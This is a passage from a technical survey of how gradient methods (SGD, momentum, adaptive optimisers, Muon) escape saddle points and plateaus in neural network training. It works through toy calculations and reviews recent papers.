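*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) puts the larger of this distance and the true starting distance into the escape formula. With η = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and σ = 0.01, the equivalent starting distance is about 0.022, and SGD that starts exactly on the saddle reaches distance 1 in about 3,800 steps. Noise a hundred times weaker raises this only to about 8,400. In simulations on a saddle with three variables, the average escape times followed the formula. Balsubramani does not claim a faster rate than earlier theorems. The formula is useful because it separates the effect of the noise from that of the curvature, and it confirms that the amount of noise has little effect on the escape time as long as there is some.

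Deliberate escapes are harder to time in real networks than on synthetic functions. Balsubramani tested a schedule that switches to a large step size and adds noise whenever progress stalls. On a synthetic function with two basins, it found the deeper minimum in every run. On ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the stall signal mostly reacted to minibatch noise. The signal was on for more than half the steps of the best of the four schedules compared, and the schedule that acted on it trained worst.

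### Noise that vanishes at the saddle

The calculation with σ assumes that the noise is still present when the weights reach the saddle, but in the toy network with one hidden unit the noise vanishes there. The loss on an example with input x and target y is ½(abx − y)², and its gradient at a = b = 0 is zero for every x and y. Every minibatch gradient is therefore also zero, so the condition of Daneshmand and colleagues fails at this saddle.

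Close to the origin, an SGD step on one example multiplies the displacement along a = b by about 1 + ηxy, so the noise changes the growth factor instead of adding a separate push. After many steps, the displacement is its initial value times the product of these factors. A typical run therefore escapes only if the average logarithm of the factor is positive, which can fail even when the average factor exceeds 1.

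Take two examples that both have input 1, with targets 1.2 and −1. The average target is 0.1, so the origin is a strict saddle, and full-batch gradient descent multiplies the displacement by 1 + 0.1η at each step. SGD picks one of the examples at random:

| Step size η | Factor for target 1.2 | Factor for target −1 | Product of the two | Typical run near the saddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.12 | 0.90 | 1.008 | moves away |
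| 0.2 | 1.24 | 0.80 | 0.992 | moves closer |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 | moves closer |
| 1 | 2.20 | 0 | 0 | loses this displacement completely |

The displacement along a = −b shrinks in all four cases, so for the three larger step sizes SGD converges to a saddle that full-batch gradient descent would leave.

These are the same factors as in an example with a single weight and a random curvature from *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* by Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021). They proved that SGD converges to the critical point whenever the average logarithm is negative. With the numbers above, this happens for step sizes between about 0.17 and 1.38. The average displacement over many runs can still grow. At step size 1, only about one run in a million still has any displacement after 20 steps, but that run's displacement is about seven million times its starting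 value, so the average is 6.7 times its starting value.

Ziyin and colleagues also showed that tuning the step size does not always help. For these numbers, a typical SGD run with the best step size up to 1 takes about 3,300 steps to get from one millionth to 1, while full-batch gradient descent with step size 1 takes about 145. As the average curvature approaches zero, the escape becomes arbitrarily slow at every step size up to 1. These results do not contradict the theorem of Ge and colleagues, because it assumes bounded noise with a part that does not fade near the saddle.

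Ziyin and colleagues describe their examples as worst cases, and sufficiently small or shrinking step sizes avoid the trap. In the toy network, the trap also requires training examples that contradict each other. If xy is positive for every example, every factor is above 1 and SGD moves away from the saddle whichever example it draws. These contradictory examples leave little to learn, since the loss is 0.610 at the saddle and 0.605 at the best weights.

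Larger networks have many places where the noise fades in this way. A unit that has no bias and outputs zero for a zero input has zero gradient on every example when all its incoming and outgoing weights are zero. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical. SGD cannot leave such *invariant sets* once it reaches them. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) proves that SGD can also be drawn towards them from nearby if the noise is strong enough compared with the curvature around the set. More noise strengthens the attraction, even when the set contains saddles or local maxima of the training loss. The paper also found that some units in trained deep networks had vanished or become duplicates.

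Noise can therefore keep training at a saddle as well as drive it away, but the resulting network is not necessarily bad. In a linear teacher-student problem, *Stochastic Collapse* links this attraction to simpler networks that generalise better (do better on new examples). The escape argument's third premise is still a problem, because it assumes that noise always helps training get away.

### Crossing a barrier out of a minimum

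Escaping a local minimum and escaping a saddle are different tasks for noise, though explanations of training often credit it with both. At a strict saddle, noise only has to provide a small initial displacement, and the curvature then amplifies it. On a level stretch, nothing amplifies the displacement, so the weights drift in a random walk. With η = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, drifting a distance of 1 takes about a million steps. SGD would leave the non-attracting regions described earlier by this kind of drift.

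The weights can leave a minimum surrounded by higher loss only if noise pushes them uphill to the lowest pass. If ΔE is the height of this barrier and T measures the strength of the noise, the expected escape time grows like e^(ΔE/T), as in the Arrhenius equation from chemistry. For SGD, T is roughly proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. If the barrier is ten times the noise level, halving the step size multiplies the escape time by about 22,000, whereas at a strict saddle it only about doubles the number of steps.

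Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, measured such escapes in linear networks with two hidden layers, 170 weights and weight decay. Without weight decay, these networks have no spurious minima. Weight decay can create them. Suppose the data contain a feature of strength s and the network has learned it to strength m. The loss for that feature is

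½(m − s)² + (3/2)κm^(2/3),

where κ is the strength of the weight decay. For small m, learning a little of the feature gains about sm but costs (3/2)κm^(2/3), which is larger. The state m = 0 is therefore a local minimum, and the network has to climb before learning the feature pays off. With one hidden layer the cost is proportional to m, so no such barrier exists.

The data had two features, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. Ersoy and Wiesner first trained the network with weight decay strong enough to suppress the weaker feature, then reduced κ to 0.32 and continued with SGD. The network stayed in the one-feature state for about 5,500 passes through the data and then abruptly learned the second feature. When they started from a state with neither feature, the total delay was more than 10,000 passes.

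They then tried five step sizes between 0.0005 and 0.005 at a fixed batch size, with 50 runs at each. The logarithm of the escape time rose almost exactly linearly with the batch size divided by the step size (R² = 0.991), as the exponential law predicts.

The barrier heights are less convincing. The slope of the fitted line implies a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05, about fifty times the 0.003 that Ersoy and Wiesner calculated for the lowest path. They attribute the difference to the other directions around that path. But in the formula they use, those directions multiply the escape time by a factor that does not depend on the noise, which shifts the line without changing its slope. An error in their estimate of the noise level would change the measured barrier.

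Their loss formula also does not match their account of the experiment. For κ = 0.32 and s = 0.8, it gives a barrier of about 0.028, a loss of 0.320 in the trapped state, and a loss of 0.340 once the network has learned the feature. By this formula, the network escaped from a lower minimum to a higher one.

The long delays also depended on the starting point, which Ersoy and Wiesner chose in order to trap the network. With the same weight decay, step size and batch size, the network learned both features in about ten passes when it started from ordinary random weights.

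## Escaping saddles by momentum and adaptive step sizes

The third premise of the escape argument is that momentum, as well as noise, helps training escape saddles. Momentum makes a displacement from the saddle grow faster, and so do optimisers such as Adam and Muon, which rescale the gradient before each step.

### How fast momentum grows a displacement

The momentum rule from the first section is known as *heavy-ball* momentum. Along a direction of curvature −γ, the slope at distance s from the saddle is −γs, so the rule becomes

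sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + ηγsₜ + β(sₜ − sₜ₋₁).

If the distance grows by the same factor 1 + g at every step, then (1 + g)² = (1 + β + ηγ)(1 + g) − β, which simplifies to

g² + (1 − β − ηγ)g − ηγ = 0.

Without momentum (β = 0), the positive solution is g = ηγ, as in the previous section. With momentum, if ηγ is much smaller than (1 − β)², the g² term hardly matters and

g ≈ ηγ/(1 − β).

With momentum β = 0.9, displacement from a saddle along a direction of negative curvature grows at roughly ten times the rate of plain gradient descent. If the learning rate η times the magnitude of the negative curvature γ is 0.001, the exact growth rate is g = 0.0092 per step. The displacement then grows from one millionth to 1 in about 1,500 steps, compared with 13,800 without momentum.

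But plain gradient descent with a step size ten times larger needs only about 1,400 steps. Near this saddle, momentum has almost exactly the same effect as a larger step size, so comparing the two methods at the same η overstates the benefit of momentum.

Momentum helps when the larger step would be unstable. Gradient descent multiplies a displacement along a direction of positive curvature L by 1 − ηL, so it diverges if η exceeds 2/L. Heavy-ball momentum is stable up to 2(1 + β)/L, or 3.8/L for β = 0.9. Suppose the loss around the saddle also has a steep upward direction with L = 1/η, a thousand times γ:

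| Rule | Steps to escape | Displacement in the steep direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, step η | 13,800 | vanishes after one step |
| Plain, step 2η | 6,900 | changes sign and never shrinks |
| Plain, step 10η | 1,400 | grows ninefold at each step |
| Momentum 0.9, step η | 1,500 | swings shrink by about 5% per step |
| Momentum 0.99, step η | 530 | swings shrink by about 0.5% per step |

In a fair comparison, with plain gradient descent at its largest stable step size, momentum escapes four to five times faster. Raising β to 0.99 helps less than the approximate formula predicts because the g² term is no longer negligible. Even as β approaches 1, g cannot rise much above √(ηγ), which is 0.032 here, so escape still takes more than 400 steps. Raising β also makes the iterates take longer to settle along the steep direction.

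Momentum can also only amplify movement that the gradients produce. If the first toy network starts exactly on the line a = −b, every gradient points along that line, so the accumulated momentum does too, and the weights never leave it.

### Theorems on accelerated and stochastic momentum

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2017), in *Accelerated Gradient Descent Escapes Saddle Points Faster than Gradient Descent*, proved a speed-up for a modified form of Nesterov's momentum, which measures the gradient a little ahead, at the point where the current speed would carry the weights. They made two changes to it:

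- When the gradient is small, the method moves the weights to a random nearby point, as perturbed gradient descent does.
- When the loss curves down too strongly between the current weights and the point ahead, the method sets the speed to zero. If the speed was low, it also tries one point forward and one back along the direction of motion, and keeps the better.

The second change fills a gap in the proof. With momentum the loss can rise for a while, so the proof uses the loss plus ‖v‖²/(2η), where v is the last move. This sum, analogous to potential plus kinetic energy, falls at each step unless the downward curvature is too strong. The proof shows that either the energy drops substantially or the weights barely move. If they barely move, the loss around them is nearly quadratic, so a growth calculation like the one above applies.

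Up to logarithmic factors, the method needs 1/ε^(7/4) steps to reach the kind of point that perturbed gradient descent reaches in 1/ε². This is a speedup of √κ, where κ = ℓ/√(ρε) is the ratio of the steepest possible curvature to the gentlest downward curvature that the method must escape. In the toy calculation, κ corresponds to 1/(ηγ). The displacement grows by a fraction of about 1/κ per step under plain gradient descent, and by about 1/√κ with momentum when 1 − β is near 1/√κ.

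The accelerated bound is better only at high accuracy. With a million weights, ε = 10⁻⁴ and the other constants near 1, acceleration saves a factor of √κ = 10, but the bound contains the sixth power of a logarithm instead of the fourth, which makes its logarithmic factor more than a hundred times larger. Both bounds are worst-case limits, so this does not mean the method is slower in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee a gain at that accuracy. Like the theorem on perturbed gradient descent, it assumes exact gradients and a smooth loss, and it does not guarantee escape from degenerate saddles. The paper left open whether ordinary Nesterov momentum would achieve the same rate without the second change.

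*A Diffusion Approximation Theory of Momentum SGD in Nonconvex Optimization* (2018) analyses momentum with minibatch noise on a problem with known saddles, in the limit of small steps. At the same step size, momentum multiplies the number of iterations needed to escape by 1 − β, partly because it strengthens the noise and partly because each iteration moves 1/(1 − β) times as far downhill. *Understanding Modern Techniques in Optimization* (2021) also covers minibatch noise and proves a speed-up by the same factor. It assumes that the momentum vector keeps, on average, a nonzero squared component along the downhill direction, which adapts the condition that Daneshmand and colleagues placed on stochastic gradients. Without momentum, a step 1/(1 − β) times larger would give the same speed-up, so for noisy training too, the gain is specific to momentum only if steep directions rule out that larger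 step.

### Rescaling each weight

A larger step size speeds up movement in every direction, including those where it does harm. Adaptive methods instead use a separate step size for each weight. RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without momentum, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the gradient by the square root of that average.

The average squared gradient is the square of the mean gradient plus the variance of the noise. Near a saddle the mean is small, so the method divides each weight's gradient by roughly the standard deviation σ of its noise. The step size becomes η/σ instead of η, which enlarges both the signal and the noise in weights with weak noise. After the division, the noise has about the same strength in every weight.

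*Escaping Saddle Points with Adaptive Gradient Methods* (Staib, Reddi and colleagues, 2019) tested this on a loss with two weights and a saddle at the origin. The curvature was 1 along the first weight and −0.1 along the second. The gradient noise had a standard deviation of 1 along the first and 0.1 along the second, so it was weaker in the downhill direction. Starting at the saddle, SGD needed a step size of 0.01 to escape as fast as RMSProp did with 0.001.

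The factor of ten is exactly 1/σ for the second weight. By the formula from the previous section, both runs get half a unit away from the saddle in about 3,100 steps, while SGD with a step of 0.001 would need about 43,000. In SGD, the larger step also magnifies the strong noise in the first weight, so the run bounces around the minimum instead of settling. RMSProp enlarges the step only where the noise is weak.

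Staib and colleagues also proved the first guarantee that an adaptive method reaches points without strongly negative curvature. The proof covers a version of RMSProp that takes an occasional larger step and rescales by a full matrix of gradient correlations, with a row and a column for each weight. Practical versions keep only the diagonal, so they equalise the noise of individual weights but not of combinations of weights. The number of steps grows like 1/ε⁵ and with a high power of the number of weights. In their analysis, rescaling helps when there is little noise in the escape direction and the rescaling fits the curvature reasonably well. For the easier goal of reaching any point with a small gradient, their bound is best for plain SGD, which does no rescaling.

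Adaptive step sizes do not remove every plateau. In the experiment by Achour and colleagues described in the first section, a linear network stalled near a degenerate saddle even though it was trained with Adam. Better escape from saddles is only one possible reason why Adam trains language models faster than SGD.

### Dividing by the curvature

The saddle-free Newton method, which Dauphin and colleagues used to restart stalled training, rescales the gradient by curvature instead of noise. At distance s from the saddle along a direction with curvature λ = −γ, the gradient is −γs. Dividing it by |λ| gives a step of length s away from the saddle, so each full step doubles the distance whatever γ is. The distance grows from one millionth to 1 in 20 steps.

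The same rule works near the degenerate saddle of the toy network with two hidden layers. When a = b = c = t and t is small, each weight has a gradient of about −t² and the curvature along the gradient direction is about −2t, so every step makes the weights 50% larger, however small they are.

Few people use the method because each step takes so much memory and computation. The Hessian of a network with n weights has n² entries. For ResNet-18, with 11 million weights, that is about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ numbers, or nearly 500 terabytes at four bytes each, and the method also needs the Hessian's eigenvectors. Jin and colleagues' paper on accelerated gradient descent calls methods that form the Hessian infeasible for high-dimensional problems. Such methods need on the order of 1/ε^(3/2) steps, which saves few steps compared with the 1/ε^(7/4) that accelerated gradient descent needs using gradients alone.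 Other methods only multiply the Hessian by a vector, which takes little computation in many applications, but their best rate is also 1/ε^(7/4).

Dividing by |λ| also magnifies minibatch noise. Many Hessian eigenvalues in large networks are close to zero, and in a direction where |λ| = 10⁻⁶, the division multiplies the noise by a million. Adding a constant to |λ| prevents this, but it slows the escape from saddles whose downward curvature is much smaller than the constant.

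### Muon near saddles

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, rescales whole directions of the gradient without computing curvature. It adds momentum to the gradient of each weight matrix, then splits the resulting matrix into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and sets all nonzero strengths to 1. It approximates the split to save time. Developers use Muon to train large language models, including DeepSeek-V4.

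The effect on saddles is clear in small linear problems. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) studies Muon without momentum on products of two matrices. Once the matrices line up with the target, the problem splits into copies of the first toy loss, ½(m − pq)², one for each feature of strength m. Gradient descent changes p in proportion to q and q in proportion to p, so both weights change slowly near the saddle at p = q = 0. Muon adds the learning rate η to each weight at every step, however close the weights are to the saddle.

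This also removes the saddles that gradient descent meets later. Suppose a network must learn features of strengths 4 and 1, and both products pq start at 10⁻⁶. Under gradient flow, the strong feature is half learned at time 3.8 and the weak one at 13.8, up to a common rescaling of time. In between, the loss plateaus near the saddle where the network has learned only the strong feature. Under Muon, both features grow at the same speed, and the weak one finishes first because its √m is smaller. Rhee and colleagues confirmed the pattern on a 32 × 32 target with features of strength 10, 5, 3.3 and so on. They do not claim a rigorous proof, but their calculations and experiments support the account.

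The fixed step length can also leave the weights stuck near the origin. If p and q start with opposite signs and both are smaller than η in magnitude, one step flips both signs and the next returns both weights to where they began. With η = 0.01, for example, weights that start at p = −0.004 and q = 0.007 move to p = 0.006 and q = −0.003, then back again, forever. With a single pair of weights and a step larger than the starting weights, half of all random starts get stuck this way, even though the origin is a strict saddle. Rhee and colleagues found that smaller steps relative to the starting weights avoid the problem, and that matrices much wider than the target make it much less likely.

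Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, extended the analysis to a simplified attention layer, the part of a language model that combines information from different positions in a text. Gradient flow passes a saddle before each of the layer's parallel units, called heads, starts to learn. Muon without momentum trains all heads at once and passes none of these saddles. The drawback is that it loses the preference for simple solutions that comes from learning one feature at a time. The researchers trained small transformers to count around a cycle of eight numbers with various skips. The SGD-trained model handled a skip missing from its training data nearly as well as a familiar one, but the Muon-trained model did poorly on it.

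Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, showed that full-batch Muon learns features in parallel. In their small-batch experiment on a low-rank matrix, however, it learned them one after another, with pronounced delays. Muon keeps only the sign of each feature's gradient. If minibatch noise is much stronger than the gradient, the sign is nearly random, and its average is proportional to the gradient, so strong features grow faster than weak ones. For two layers, their formula gives the right order but shorter delays than the experiment showed. They suspect this is because real minibatch noise has more structure than their model assumes. In the formula, the delays lengthen with depth.

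There is no solid evidence that Muon shortens plateaus caused by saddles in large networks. *Dimension-Free Saddle-Point Escape in Muon* (Long, Gu and Xie, 2026) makes the strongest claim. It proves that Muon's escape time does not grow with the number of weights D, while that of AdamW, a common variant of Adam, grows at least as fast as √D. The theorem assumes that the gradient near the saddle consists of a few strong directions plus independent noise in every entry, so it does not cover saddles where the noise vanishes. The paper's version of Muon also multiplies each update by the square root of the matrix width, so part of its advantage in large matrices comes from a larger step.

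In their simulations, Muon's escape time stayed constant or fell as the matrix width rose from 256 to 8,192, while AdamW's grew. They then trained a language model with 160 million weights for 10,000 steps with each method. Muon reached a lower loss, and its loss was about a hundred times less steep along the main gradient direction of the one weight matrix they examined. They did not check whether either run had passed near a critical point, so the lower loss could have causes other than faster escape from saddles.

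Other experiments on large models also leave it unclear whether saddles slow training. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a language model with 162 million weights and found that the number of directions its weight matrices effectively used rose by only 0.6% when the batch size quadrupled, but they did not look for plateaus. *When and Why Muon Wins* (2026) reports that a language model with 1.34 billion weights reached a validation loss of 3.22 with Muon and 6.22 with SGD with momentum after a billion tokens (word fragments), while ResNet-20 reached the same final accuracy with both. Slow escape from saddles could explain the language model's higher loss with SGD, but so could steep directions that force SGD to take small steps, and the final losses are not enough to tell which.

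## Flat saddles and long plateaus in training

Noise and momentum get training away from a strict saddle quickly because the displacement from it grows by a fixed percentage at every step. Near a degenerate saddle, that percentage shrinks to zero as the weights approach the saddle, so the same methods can take far longer. The second premise of the escape argument is that the saddles are strict, which excludes this case. That premise is false for the toy network with two hidden layers, which has a degenerate saddle at the origin, and for deep networks that start from very small weights.

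### Escape from the toy saddles

The toy network with one hidden unit has the loss ½(ab − 1)², and the one with two hidden layers has ½(abc − 1)². Suppose gradient flow starts with every weight equal to a small positive number ε. The weights then stay equal, and their common value w follows

dw/dt = w(1 − w²) with two weights,

dw/dt = w²(1 − w³) with three.

While w is small, the factors in brackets are close to 1. With two weights, w grows as εeᵗ and reaches 1 at about time ln(1/ε). With three, dw/dt = w², so 1/w falls by one per unit of time and w reaches 1 at about time 1/ε. Starting from ε = 0.01, the escape takes about 4.6 time units with two weights and about 100 with three, or about 46 and roughly 1,000 steps at a step size of 0.1.

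A chain of r weights gives dw/dt ≈ wʳ⁻¹, and the time to grow from ε to 1 rises steeply with r:

| Weights in the chain | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| 4 | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 333 | 333,000 | 333 million |

The loss curve of the three-weight network stays nearly flat for a long time, then drops sharply. Starting from ε = 0.01, w takes 90 time units to reach 0.1, while the loss falls only from 0.500 to 0.499. In the next nine units, the network's output climbs from 0.001 to ½. The same smooth equation governs the whole run, including the drop.

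Starting a thousand times closer to a strict saddle adds a fixed number of steps, but at the three-weight saddle it makes the wait a thousand times longer. A random kick that moves the weights from 0.001 to 0.01 therefore cuts the wait from about 1,000 time units to 100. Minibatch noise gives no such kick near the origin, because each example's gradient also shrinks like w². Momentum of 0.9 shortens the wait about tenfold, but the wait remains inversely proportional to the starting distance.

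The guarantee that random starts almost never end at a strict saddle does not carry over to degenerate saddles either. On the loss x³, gradient descent with small steps from any small positive x approaches zero but never passes it, although the loss is lower for every negative x. About half of all random starts near zero therefore end at the saddle. In the three-weight network, gradient flow from a = b = c = −0.01 also converges to the origin, but if the weights differ even slightly in size, one of them eventually changes sign, and the weights then grow.

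### A law for deep nonlinear networks

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, extended this calculation to networks with smooth nonlinear units. Their networks have one output and any number of layers. The first r layers start with weights of size about ε, and the others start at ordinary size. Up to constant factors, gradient flow on the squared error escapes after a time of

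- 1/Γ if r = 1,
- ln(1/ε)/Γ if r = 2,
- 1/(Γεʳ⁻²) if r is 3 or more.

Γ, the length of the vector E[yx] (the average of the target times the input), measures how strongly the target correlates with the inputs. "Escape" means that the small layers have grown to a fixed small size, which can happen before the loss visibly drops.

The total depth affects only the constant factors. A network with 20 layers, two of which start small, escapes in logarithmic time, while a network with three layers that all start small needs a time proportional to 1/ε. The proof reduces the whole network to the toy equation:

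1. Near the origin, each unit works on the nearly straight part of its activation function. The network is therefore almost linear and responds only to the linear part of the target, which pushes the first layer in a single direction, that of E[yx].
2. In a linear network, gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers constant. In the toy networks, for example, a² − b² never changes. With smooth units the difference drifts, at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where σ is the activation function and z the sum a unit receives. For tanh this is about −2z³/3, or −0.0007 at z = 0.1, so the drift is negligible while signals are small.
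3. The small layers therefore grow together, and the other layers hardly move. The common size w of the small layers follows dw/dt ∝ Γwʳ⁻¹.

Rawal and DeWeese tested the law by solving gradient flow for tanh networks with r from 1 to 6. For each r, they set the unknown constant from the run with the smallest ε and used it to predict the escape times of the other runs. The predictions closely matched the measured times. With r = 4, raising ε fivefold cut the measured escape time by a factor of about 35, while the constant changed by less than 10%. The constant changed by almost the same amounts with GELU and SiLU units, two smooth relatives of the ReLU.

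They also tested the role of Γ, using targets made of several nonlinear features that could reinforce or cancel each other. Predictions based on Γ missed the measured times by 0.8% on average, compared with 49% for predictions that added up the features' strengths and ignored their directions. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, a constant taken from a single MNIST run predicted the escape times for both datasets, and the predictions also held for ordinary gradient descent and SGD.

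The law does not apply if Γ is zero. This is the case for parity, which a later section covers, and for the three-point dataset from the section on bad minima, whose targets are the same for x and −x. Any escape then depends on higher-order correlations and takes a different amount of time. The theory also does not cover ReLUs, which have a kink at zero.

Another assumption is that the network's initial output already correlates positively with the target, by at least a fixed fraction of the correlation's maximum possible size. Flipping the sign of the last layer's weights flips the sign of this correlation, so at most half of the random starts from a symmetric distribution can meet the condition.

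The main restriction is that the starting weights must be small. Common initialisations keep signals roughly the same size from layer to layer, so no layer is small in the sense of the law, and the delay does not arise. The second premise therefore fails for deep networks that start close to zero, but this result is not evidence that it fails at the start of ordinary training.

Training can also start near a flat point when the weights are not small. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (Brito, 2026) studies a single unit trained to find one of N hidden features in data with N inputs, with its weight vector held at length 1. At a random start, the overlap d between the weights and the nearest feature is small, about √(2 ln N/N), which is 0.30 for 100 inputs and 0.04 for 10,000.

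For features with a symmetric distribution, the slope of the objective is proportional to d³, as in a chain of four weights. Brito estimates that learning time grows as N³/(ln N)² even with the best step size. For skewed features, the slope is proportional to d², and simulations matched the predicted growth in learning time of N²/ln N. The estimate assumes that the weights move straight to the nearest feature.

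### Plateaus near duplicated units

Training can also slow down when two hidden units become nearly identical. In 2000, Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari traced plateaus to such duplicates, using a network with output v₁tanh(w₁x) + v₂tanh(w₂x) trained to learn 2tanh(x) − tanh(4x).

Duplicate units slow training because they create lines of critical points. Suppose v\*tanh(w\*x) is the best fit that a single unit can achieve. A two-unit network with w₁ = w₂ = w\* gives the same output whenever v₁ + v₂ = v\*, so these settings form a line in weight space. Every point on the line is critical, because the gradients of the two-unit network contain the same correlations that are zero at the best single-unit fit.

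To leave the line, the units have to move apart. If w₁ changes by v₂s and w₂ by −v₁s, the first-order effects on the output cancel, and the loss changes by about

½Mv\*v₁v₂s²,

where M is the average of the error times x²tanh″(w\*x). The sign depends on v₁v₂. If the loss falls when both output weights have the same sign, it rises when they have opposite signs, and the reverse also holds. One part of the line thus consists of strict saddles. The other consists of local minima, provided that the single-unit fit is itself a minimum that curves upward in every direction. Close to the ends of the saddle part, where v₁ or v₂ is near zero, the downhill curvature is tiny and the escape is slow.

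The exclusive-or network's long plateau, described earlier, is an example. Noise does not always help duplicated units separate. Yuzuru Sato and colleagues found in 2022 that a certain amount of randomness in the data lengthens these plateaus by synchronizing the units, when training draws a new example at each step.

Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, simplified the target function to 2tanh(x), which one unit can produce exactly, and kept two units in the student network. They generated 100 examples, with and without noise in the targets, and ran gradient descent for two million steps. The weights first approached a region of saddles, where the loss plateaued. The weights then moved slowly past values that reproduce the true function, and with noisy targets they ended at a solution that fits the noise.

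Maleknia and Sato measured the curvature of the loss during training, which few studies of plateaus do. The loss curved downward in two directions on the plateau and typically in one near the true function. Both counts fit the theory. At the origin, each unit contributes a copy of the two-weight toy saddle, which has one downhill direction. Where one unit has split into two copies, the only downhill direction moves the copies apart.

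These saddles are strict, so they do not contradict the second premise, but they still delay training if the downhill curvature is small. The idea that training generally passes several saddles before it settles is still a conjecture based on these simulations. Maleknia and Sato describe the true weights as a saddle when the targets are noisy, but they also prove that those weights are then almost never a critical point. The saddle must therefore lie nearby, presumably where both units are copies of the single unit that fits the noisy data best.

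### From saddle to saddle

If training escapes one saddle and then approaches another, the loss curve has several plateaus. The clearest examples are deep linear networks. In the earlier comparison with Muon, gradient flow learned a feature of strength 4 well before one of strength 1, with a plateau near a saddle in between. A third layer of weights makes that plateau much longer. If each feature has its own chain of weights that all start at 0.01, the network half learns the two features at times 1.3 and 4.6 with two layers, and at times 25 and 99 with three. With three layers, the saddle in between is degenerate too.

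Each saddle in this sequence is the best fit the network can achieve with a limited number of features, so training passes from simple functions to more complex ones. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved such dynamics for deep linear networks in 2014. According to Rawal and DeWeese, Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2021 that the time to escape the first saddle grows logarithmically in 1/ε with two layers of weights and as a power of 1/ε with more.

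In the networks of Rawal and DeWeese, a target made of several nonlinear features produces a single first escape, not one for each feature. With a single output, E[yx] is one vector, so the network's overlaps with all the features grow together in fixed ratios. A linear network needs several outputs to learn in separate stages, because the correlation between inputs and targets is then a matrix with several independent directions. Rawal and DeWeese's theory ends at the first escape, and they leave open whether a nonlinear network is delayed again while learning the rest of the target.

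*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) studies those later stages for ReLUs and similar units. In a network with L layers of weights that starts at a small scale δ, the weights remain of order δ for a time proportional to 1/δᴸ⁻², the same power as in the law for smooth units. Meanwhile, they turn towards a direction in which the network's output correlates with the targets. In many units, the incoming and outgoing weights shrink towards zero together, and the network then approaches a saddle at which only a few units are active.

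Kumar and Haupt proved that gradient flow starting close enough to such a saddle stays there for a long time, while the small weights again settle on a direction. In their experiments, training then moved to another saddle with more active units. They used this observation to design an algorithm that trains a network with one unit per layer, adds a unit with carefully chosen weights and trains again. They did not prove that ordinary training of a deep network follows such a sequence of saddles from beginning to end. Such proofs exist for linear networks and for some networks with one hidden layer on special data.

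The later saddles may be less flat than the origin. If a silent ReLU unit has active units before and after it, its contribution to the output is proportional to one incoming weight times one outgoing weight, however many layers the network has. Its weights then grow exponentially, as in the two-weight toy loss, as long as the current error correlates with something the unit could add. Deep linear networks lack this correlation, so their later saddles can be degenerate. Nonlinear networks usually don't have this problem, so training a deep one could start at a degenerate saddle at the origin and then pass mostly saddles with logarithmic escape times.

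Yedi Zhang, Andrew Saxe and Peter Latham presented a broader account in 2026. According to Rawal and DeWeese, it explains staged learning in linear, ReLU, convolutional and attention-based networks through motion between invariant sets like those described earlier, in which two units are identical or one is silent. Each set corresponds to a smaller network, so the learned function becomes more complex as training moves from one set to the next.

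### Partial solutions in transformers

When *transformers*, the networks behind current language models, learn simple rules, they often stay at the same loss for a long time and then improve suddenly. Their attention layers give each earlier position in a text a weight, or attention score.

In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) connected some of these plateaus to points where the gradient nearly vanishes. In their task, a different random rule generates each sequence, so the network has to estimate the rule from the sequence itself. Under each rule, the next token depends on the n − 1 tokens before it. The best method finds earlier places where the same n − 1 tokens occurred and counts what followed. Simpler methods use fewer preceding tokens, and the simplest just counts how often each token has appeared.

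Varre and colleagues built weights that make a simplified two-layer transformer carry out each of the simpler methods, such as using only the last token when the rule depends on the last two. They showed that the gradient at these weights approaches zero as the sequences get longer and the weights get larger.

- The network's output and its sensitivity to the weights then depend only on the last token. Among all sequences that end in that token, the prediction is correct on average, so the errors cancel in the gradient.
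- The attention head that should look two tokens back is switched off, and the next layer ignores it. The weights on both sides are zero, so neither receives a gradient, as at the origin of the toy networks.

In an experiment with a vocabulary of five tokens, sequences of length 32 and rules that depend on two preceding tokens, the loss fell in steps. At first, both heads in the first layer spread their attention evenly over all earlier tokens. On the next plateau, both attended to the previous token. The loss dropped again when one head switched to the token before that. Until then the two heads had done the same thing, much like the duplicated units in the tanh network.

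The theorem identifies candidates for the plateaus but does not establish that the experiment came close to one. With weights of scale c and sequences of length T, the bound on the gradient is, up to constants,

√c·(mean squared error of the counts) + T√c·e⁻ᶜ.

Frequencies estimated from T tokens normally have a squared error of order 1/T, which is not tiny for 32 tokens. Varre and colleagues also did not compute the Hessian at these points, so they could be strict saddles, degenerate saddles or something else.

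### A plateau with a slope

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, calculated the slope on a plateau of this kind. Each element of their sequences is one of ten states and depends only on the element before it. The network soon learns to predict from how often each state has appeared. Much later, it abruptly learns to look up what followed earlier occurrences of the current state.

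They simplified the transformer until two numbers dominated this change. δ measures how strongly the first layer attends to the immediately preceding state, and β measures how strongly the second layer attends to places where that preceding state matches the current one. Both are zero on the plateau, and the new method needs both to be nonzero. A rough calculation that replaces sums with their averages gives a loss that depends on the two numbers only through their product, βδ. The two-weight toy loss has the same shape near its origin, so the plateau would be a strict saddle.

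A more careful calculation finds small first-order terms as well:

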